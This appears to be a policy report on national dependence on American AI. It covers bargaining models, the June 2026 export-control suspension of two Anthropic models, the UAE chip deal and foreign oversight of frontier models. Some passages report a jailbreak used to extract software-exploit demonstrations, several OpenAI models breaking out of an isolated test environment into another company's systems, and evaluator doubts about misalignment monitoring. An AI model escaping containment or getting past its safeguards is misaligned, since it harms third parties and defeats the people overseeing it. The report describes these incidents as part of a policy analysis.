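*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that comparing countries in pairs misses the power a government gains from authority over the hubs of international networks. Many of these networks run through only a few hubs. Banks worldwide, for example, arrange payments through a messaging service called SWIFT. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Britain had this advantage in an earlier age of globalisation, when so much trade, finance and insurance went through London that British military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

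A government also needs suitable laws and institutions. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to gather information and to cut other states off. On the internet, the American government could make companies hand over information, but it had no institution for cutting other states off. With AI, it can also cut them off, as its June 2026 export-control order on two Anthropic models showed.

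The panopticon effect is easier to guard against. When a labour ministry sends letters to a foreign model, they go to the provider's servers, where a foreign government might be able to demand them. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) recommends confidential computing, which lets a model work on data that even the cloud company can't read. At least two American companies offer it in data centres in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. But it costs more than ordinary cloud computing, and it doesn't stop the provider from ending the service.

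Farrell and Newman argue that a successful hub tends to attract even more users. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks already use it, and many of them would have to switch together for a better service to replace it. Farrell and Newman are replying to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought that networks would have several hubs and become more equal over time.

AI models fit Farrell and Newman's argument about hubs less well than chips and cloud services do, because a few companies dominate chips and cloud services. A translator in Lisbon gains little when a translator in Berlin uses the same model, and customers on the marketplace OpenRouter switch to newer models within months. But even if no single model is a hub, most of the leading ones are under American jurisdiction.

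### How a fallback changes the price

In the model that Clayton and colleagues use, a powerful country threatens to withdraw an input unless a foreign firm or government does what it wants. The target can comply and keep access (its "inside option") or refuse and lose access (its "outside option"), and it will comply only if doing so leaves it better off. The powerful country can therefore gain power by making its input more attractive or the alternatives worse.

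A simple example shows how this works. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a state and costs the provider nothing to supply. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the price is

*P* = ½(*v* − *o* + *c*),

where *v*, *o* and *c* are again the value of access, the value of the fallback and the switching cost. With no fallback, the deal creates a gain of 100 and the price is 50. If the state could use an open-weight model worth 80 instead, the deal adds only 20, and the price falls to 10. The state pays much less even though it never uses the fallback.

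Once the state has rewritten software and trained staff around the provider's model, leaving might cost the state 30. Its fallback is then worth only 50, and the price rises to 25 at the next negotiation, much as lost skills raised the price in Levy Yeyati's model.

A state can make a policy concession instead of paying money. If it would pay 25 to keep access, it might instead drop a tax on foreign technology companies that brings in 20, or stop buying equipment from the supplier's rival. Such a concession can be worth far more to the supplier's government than the state loses by making it.

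Clayton and colleagues also find that a small alternative matters most when one supplier controls nearly everything. The step from 85 to 95 percent of an input adds a lot of power, because a medium-sized economy could have survived on those 10 percentage points. A standard formula for how buyers substitute between products shows why. If a country spends a share *ω* of its budget for an input on one supplier, losing that supplier reduces what the same budget can provide to

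(1 − *ω*)<sup>1/(σ − 1)</sup>

of its earlier level, where σ measures how readily the country can switch. With σ at 5, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share cuts the input by 53 percent. At 85 percent the cut is 38 percent. A reduction in the supplier's share from 50 to 40 percent helps much less, lowering the loss only from 16 to 12 percent. A country that gets almost all its AI from one place can therefore become much safer by moving a tenth of it elsewhere, provided that it could expand the alternative in a crisis.

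### When the user makes the investment

Economists once expected foreign companies to lose bargaining power over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the "obsolescing bargain". Before it invests, a mining company can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize the mine.

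In 1971 Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, received none.

Manufacturers kept their bargaining power better than mining companies did. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and did not find the built-in loss of power that was common in mining. Factories are easier to move than mines, and a host country may want the company's next technology as well as its current one. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign carmakers before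 they arrived, when they wanted access to its market. Later, local firms came to rely on the carmakers, which made it harder for the government to confront the carmakers.

AI access takes the Mexican pattern further because the provider may have built nothing in the country. The user makes the unrecoverable investment, which strengthens the provider's position. A state can partly protect itself by agreeing on a multi-year price before it adopts a model, but this contract would not bind the provider's government.

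A data centre in the user's country gives the provider something to lose too. If the provider in the example had paid for one and would lose 20 by leaving, an equal split of the gains would lower the price after adoption from 25 to 15. The state could also tax the data centre or cut off its electricity. This leverage weakens as the chips age, and a seized data centre would be much less useful without the provider's newest models.

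Bargaining power also depends on who paid for the data centre. If a local company bought the building and the chips, the foreign provider has much less to lose by leaving, and the country has made another investment that depends on foreign supplies. The data centre may look like Vernon's mine, which a foreign investor paid for, even when the host has taken most of the risk.

### A provider and its government want different things

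A provider usually wants to keep selling, while its government may care more about a war, a rival or a trade dispute. Vernon worried about this too, calling multinational companies "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence" in a 1981 article quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000).

The bargaining example can show the difference. Suppose the state agrees on a price with an American provider, and the American government then threatens to cut off all American models. The last row adds a second American provider that is equally good and sells at its cost of zero.

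| Situation | Price | What the state keeps | Fallback if all American models stop | Largest concession it would make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Foreign open-weight fallback, before adoption | 10 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| The same fallback, after adoption | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| The same, with a second American provider | 15 | 85 | 50 | 35 |

Competition between the two American companies saves the state 10, but it also means the state would lose 10 more if the US government blocked both. Low prices benefit customers, but they can also increase the power of the provider's government.

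That government can also choose whom to threaten. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare threats against firms with threats against their government. They imagine that the United States wants a small European country to give up equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The equipment is more useful when many firms use it, so each firm that gives it up makes the next one easier to persuade. A national government would be harder to push because it would take this effect into account, while a firm that considers only its own costs would not.

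Threatening the government has a different advantage, since a supplier can use one sector's dependence to change what another sector buys. Suppose the United States threatens to cut off a country's access to American AI unless it gives up Chinese equipment. The country's hospitals would lose 40 without American AI but don't use Chinese equipment. Its phone companies would lose only 5 without American AI and 20 by giving up Chinese equipment, so they would reject the demand. But their government would face a total loss of 45 if it refused, and could order the phone companies to comply at a loss of 20.

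A provider can disagree sharply with its own government. In the United States, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions.

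The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one in September 2026. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

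Both sides have a reasonable concern. An army can't rely on a tool if the seller might restrict it during a war, and a company may not want to help with uses that it considers dangerous. The government's argument is similar to that of other countries. A ministry in Nairobi has at least as much reason as the Pentagon to worry about an American company's control over its models, and much less power over the company. The case also suggests that foreign customers can rely on a provider's promises only to the extent that the provider can resist its own government.

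### Why threats drive customers away

A supplier's government can weaken its own position by using its power too freely. Suppose the state in the example has no fallback but could spend 60 a year on one worth 80, with no switching costs. If it expects to give the provider only money, the fallback isn't worth building, because it would lower the price from 50 to 10 and so save only 40.

Now suppose the state expects the American government to demand as much as it can. Without a fallback, the state would pay the provider 50, make concessions worth up to 50, and keep nothing. With a fallback, it would pay 10, concede 10, spend 60 on the fallback, and keep 20. It therefore builds the fallback, and the American side gets 20. If the American government could convincingly promise to make no demands, the state would not build the fallback. The state would keep 50 and the provider would get 50, so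 both sides would be better off.

Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general model. Other countries respond to coercion by subsidising domestic alternatives and restricting the powerful country's products. Each ignores the harm this does to everyone else, such as making a shared payment system less useful. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all are worse off than they would be without coercion or defences against it. This result is deliberately extreme, and their estimates suggest that a little diversification in the right inputs would provide much of the security. But the result explains why a powerful country might accept rules that limit only itself.

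The American AI Exports Program is partly an attempt to keep customers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department began accepting applications from groups of American companies, which compete for federal support to sell packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad. The Trump administration says "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology". A country might get good technology for less than it would otherwise pay. CNAS thinks fears of a "kill switch" may be overblown and gives Honduras as an example of a deal with local participation. The Californian company MeetKai set up AI infrastructure there through the state-owned telecoms company Hondutel.

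The argument against such a package is that it leaves the most important parts under American control. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that these include the chips, models and cloud services, even when a local company runs the building. Many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change the rules, so an offer of more American technology doesn't address their main concern. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, a subsidised package improves a customer's inside option but not its outside option, so the customer becomes richer but also has more to lose.

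CNAS recommends that the program include American open-weight models and favour bids with local partners. Downloaded weights would help most, since they improve the buyer's outside option. CNAS also warns against hosting everything domestically. When Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the country's rules on where companies could store data made it harder to switch to servers abroad, and banks and payment systems suffered severe outages.

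### What did the UAE give for its chips?

The UAE had more to offer than most buyers because it has money to invest and cheap energy. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers cheap energy one of middle powers' best bargaining chips. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, a state-run Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

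The UAE accepted conditions along with the computers. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power, and the UAE promised strict measures to keep the technology from reaching anyone else. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* also linked the campus to Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE's ambassador said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations would face regular audits, third-party checks and oversight from both governments.

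Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not approve a large chip shipment until November 2025, when it authorised the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Before approving the sale, American officials reportedly pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges. They also required security measures and reporting, and used the export licences to limit China's remote access to data centres in the UAE.

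On 14 July 2026 the American government gave up most of this leverage by moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export-control category that includes traditional American allies. Emirati companies therefore no longer need licences for advanced AI chips, and the limits on Chinese remote access lapsed with them. The Commerce Department, quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, explained the move by citing the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American security interests.

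Just Security argues that the United States gave away control over computing power and got little for it. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. Just Security suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped, but acknowledges that the administration may have wanted to reward support in the war with Iran and strengthen ties with an important regional power. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more oversight.

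The UAE's success doesn't prove that buyers in general have much power, because few countries can offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment or support in a war. The UAE still depends on American technology, and a later administration could restore the restrictions. By then the UAE might have spent far more on buildings and power plants that need American chips, leaving it in a weaker position than in 2025. Its investors seem to be hedging, as the Abu Dhabi fund MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre project anchored by Mistral.

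### What limits a supplier's power

Competition among one country's providers keeps prices down but doesn't restrain that country's government, so a dependent state gains most from an alternative in another jurisdiction. Chinese open-weight models currently offer an alternative to American ones, but CNAS notes that Beijing has drafted export controls that could restrict future releases. A state that replaced every American model with a Chinese one would also remain nearly as dependent on foreign suppliers.

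Providers need foreign customers too. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier developers have more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate. A company with that much debt can't casually give up a large market. But Hirschman's asymmetry still applies. A country that brings in 1 percent of a provider's revenue can't do it much harm by leaving, even if the provider runs half of that country's public services. Twenty such countries negotiating together would account for a fifth of its revenue. A market as large as India might have some influence by itself.

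Lost revenue may not deter the provider's government, which can decide that security matters more. Foreign customers might then have to rely on the provider to lobby for them. A multinational can bring its government into a dispute. According to Eden and colleagues, oil companies that opposed Canada's National Energy Program in the 1980s enlisted Washington's help, moved drilling rigs out of the country and cancelled investments, and defeated the program. An AI provider could use its connections in Washington to help its foreign customers, but only when its interests match theirs.

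Other countries also control parts of the supply chain that American AI companies need. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on them. In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could answer an American threat with one of its own.

This threat would be hard to use. If ASML stopped its deliveries, American companies could keep running the chips they already had, so the harm would build much more slowly than when a provider cuts off a model. Both companies would lose important customers, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. The United States can also apply pressure in the other direction. Clayton and colleagues use ASML as an example of a company it could press, directly or through the Dutch government, to stop selling to China.

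A country without a company like ASML would need help from a country that has one. Portugal, for example, might be safer if the European Union agreed in advance to treat a cut-off of one member as a cut-off of all. But the Dutch would then have to risk ASML's sales to protect Portuguese hospitals, and an American government might doubt that they would take that risk.

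## What did the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models show?

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It had never before applied such controls to an AI model. Foreign customers got no warning, and even close allies were not exempt. But the order lasted only 18 days, Americans lost access too, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

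### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. This covered foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other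 models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

On 26 June the government allowed over 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter that extended this permission to the foreign employees of approved organisations and of Anthropic. A German engineer at an approved company in Virginia could therefore use Mythos 5, while a power company in Germany could not.

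The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

### How serious was the safeguard problem?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

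Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, an account that *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside the company's. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

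Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models instead. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

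Anthropic tested only the reported jailbreak, however, and it expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government had reason to worry about that, but it has given outsiders little evidence to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers at the department's AI testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after its June changes.

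To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product was slightly more restrictive when users regained access.

### How a letter stopped a service

American export-control law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use them. The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule, but it can also notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that Commerce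 can send a letter without their approval.

The Biden administration's broader AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, limited exports of advanced chips by country and added the weights of some AI models to the control list. India was in the rule's second tier and would have needed licences for advanced chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, saying the rule had stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

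For a ministry abroad that uses a model online, the consequences depend on what Washington controls.

| What the government controls | Example | What the ministry loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences for chip exports | Nothing at first, but local data centres become harder to equip |
| A model's weights | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Nothing, because the weights stay on the provider's servers |
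| Access to a running model | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 | The service |

The legal basis for controlling access is doubtful. Someone in Nairobi who sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia receives an answer, not a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests its supporters thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

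The government could argue that access gives away part of the technology, since a rival can train a model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program. Yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that help someone build equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would more naturally justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user.

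The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to stop exports to every country. Its other basis was the department's power to control emerging technologies, and the department had never used that power before, according to an export-control expert cited by Reuters.

Despite these doubts, a customer with a strong legal case against such an order could lose the service for weeks. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic disagreed but complied within hours. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

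### What did users abroad lose?

Foreign users lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts. The harm this caused them is much less clear. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, as saying that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. The quoted remarks include no hospital names and no examples of harm to patients. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it.

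The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies India's concerns as a "hazard", meaning they could lead to harm but had not yet done so. An AI system assigned this label from press reports, which may have missed private losses.

The short interruption could have done the most harm in cybersecurity. Banks and hospitals can use these models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. An 18-day delay may do no damage, but it gives an attacker more time to find the same flaw first. The victim might never learn that the suspended model would have found it.

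The formula for the cost of a cut-off helps explain why most users probably lost little. Suppose Fable 5 was worth 100 a month to a company and the older Claude Opus 4.8 was worth 90. Eighteen days without Fable 5 would cost the company about 6, with almost no switching cost because it already used Anthropic's service. If all American models had stopped, which the June order did not test, and the company's fallback was worth 40, the same 18 days would have cost 36, plus the cost of switching.

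### How allies reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he also welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. At the G7 summit on 17 June, he promised more money for French AI companies in case international cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shutdown. French politicians from the right to the far left called for technological independence.

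The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption, but that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but this close security relationship did not protect British users from the suspension. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

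Not all of this spending was a response to the order. The European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Canada had published its AI strategy just before the G7 summit. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was less critical than Macron. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said that European use of the best models would benefit both sides, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models.

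India sought a promise of continued access to US technology when S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its technology ministry, met Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, in late June. Krishnan told reporters afterwards that the Americans had said they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

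This assurance is weaker than it sounds because it would not stop Washington from withholding a new model. It also came from the State Department, and the Commerce Department can send another letter without State's approval. Krishnan seemed aware of the risk, and said that countries need at least three or four reliable suppliers for a variety of technologies.

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these launches as responses to the order and argue that it destroyed trust in American AI. The marketing may well have been a response, but Z.ai could not have trained its model in a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of use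 on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. That growth began long before June, so it doesn't measure how many customers the order drove away.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", an American power to turn off digital services that other countries depend on. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the United States did not aim the order at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When it refused, export controls, which apply to foreigners, were the strongest tool they could use immediately. A direct ban on Americans' use would have had a much weaker legal basis. In the 1990s, the US government similarly restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

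Christakis's account fits the facts better than a plan to hurt Europe does, since the government seems to have accepted a shutdown that also affected Americans. The administration may also have been motivated by its feud with Anthropic, which had already led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither explanation should reassure a dependent state much, because European governments lost access over a dispute between an American company and its government, and good relations with Washington did not help them. They could perhaps have negotiated if Europe had been the target.

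Foreign users may also have benefited because Anthropic couldn't identify them. The company had to shut out Americans too, so American businesses and security experts had their own reasons to want the models back. If providers learn to check nationality quickly, the government could cut off foreigners alone. American customers would keep their access and have less reason to object, so such an order might last longer.

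The reversal shows that the cut-off hurt the United States. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This gives Washington a reason to keep future interruptions short, at least in peacetime.

### The prosecutor's email account

An earlier dispute involved one person, Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

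The two statements are compatible if only Khan's account stopped working. Whether Microsoft or the court decided to disable it remains disputed. Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost access to an American service because of the sanctions.

Sanctions can therefore single out a person or an organisation, which the order to Anthropic did not do. They also avoid part of the legal problem with that order. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government would not have to show that using a cloud service counts as an export. Losing an email account can be more disruptive than losing a three-day-old model, because people have built years of work around the account.

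### Delay instead of interruption

The government has since had less need to withdraw models after release. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government a new model up to 30 days before launch and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June. OpenAI did so at the government's request, without an export-control order. Anthropic has promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

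The process is voluntary, but the government can pressure companies that stay out of it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process.

A delayed launch does less damage than a sudden withdrawal, because nobody has yet built anything on the new model. But a bank in Frankfurt that got a model a month after its American competitors would spend that month without the best tool for finding flaws in its software.

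## Can a state oversee AI that it cannot build?

A bank in Frankfurt can start using a new American AI model even if it arrives a month late, but the officials who supervise the bank must decide whether the model is safe enough to handle customers' accounts, and they may know little more than what the provider has told them. States often supervise products they can't make, so overseeing AI isn't hopeless, though the difficulty depends on the specific task.

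### Where a border gets in the way

Suppose the officials hear that a model sometimes reveals one customer's data to another. They have to find out which banks use which version, test the model, obtain the provider's records of the problem, assess them, order a change and make sure the provider obeys.

| Step | What it requires | How much foreign ownership matters |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is deployed | Reports from users and providers | Somewhat, because banks know what they bought but the provider can change it |
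| Test it | Access, computers and skilled testers | A lot for an online model, little for downloaded weights |
| Obtain the records | A legal right or the provider's consent | A lot, because the files and the people who understand them are abroad |
| Judge the records | Experts | Indirectly, because foreign providers compete for the same experts |
| Order a change | A law | Little |
| Enforce the order | Something the provider would hate to lose | A lot, especially if its government takes its side |

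A secretive company can be hard to oversee even for a regulator in its own country, but that regulator can send inspectors to the company's offices, question employees and perhaps prosecute managers.

Outside testers may not know which model they are testing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the service passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic told users about the switch except when it suspected them of distillation. Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible two days later. Until then, a tester who triggered the distillation filter could have measured Opus 4.8 while believing it was Fable 5.

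Some models can also do harm before they go on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how the companies use and contain them. A foreign regulator that examined only the products on sale would have missed this risk.

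### Access by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. Few other governments had such early access, but AISI depended on Anthropic's cooperation to get it.

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the first users were mainly American, including government agencies, companies and several banks, but that AISI could also test the model.

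The European Union waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not yet secured any, according to IAPP. Around the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). At about the same time, it extended the programme to 150 more companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements (ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

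ENISA also had to agree to terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how the agency would secure its access. According to heise online, the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Anthropic had good reason to worry about theft of a dangerous model, but a public authority may not want to open its networks to a company that the EU regulates.

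The American order of June 2026 then shut ENISA out, although some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after five months of negotiations, and by then was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

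At least two public bodies outside the United States gained access to a Mythos model in 2026, months apart. ENISA's access is useful for finding flaws in European software but does little for oversight of Anthropic, because ENISA can't order the company to change its model.

### How much depends on what the developer shows

Tests show how a model behaves under test conditions, but outsiders need a company's records to judge how it trains, monitors and uses its models. Reviews by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how much the choice of records can affect the findings.

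In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. One section argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were less persuaded by the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

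The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Lisbon with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring more, however good its experts were. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

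METR's access improved in October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding and its own (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto.

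Anthropic can still redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave foreign governments unable to check METR's conclusions.

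The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also described the speed-up differently. The public version put it at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions are consistent with that figure, but the public one sounds much more reassuring. METR, which had access to the private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

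METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access can't force it to give them a missing file, and a government that relies on METR has even less control over what METR sees.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

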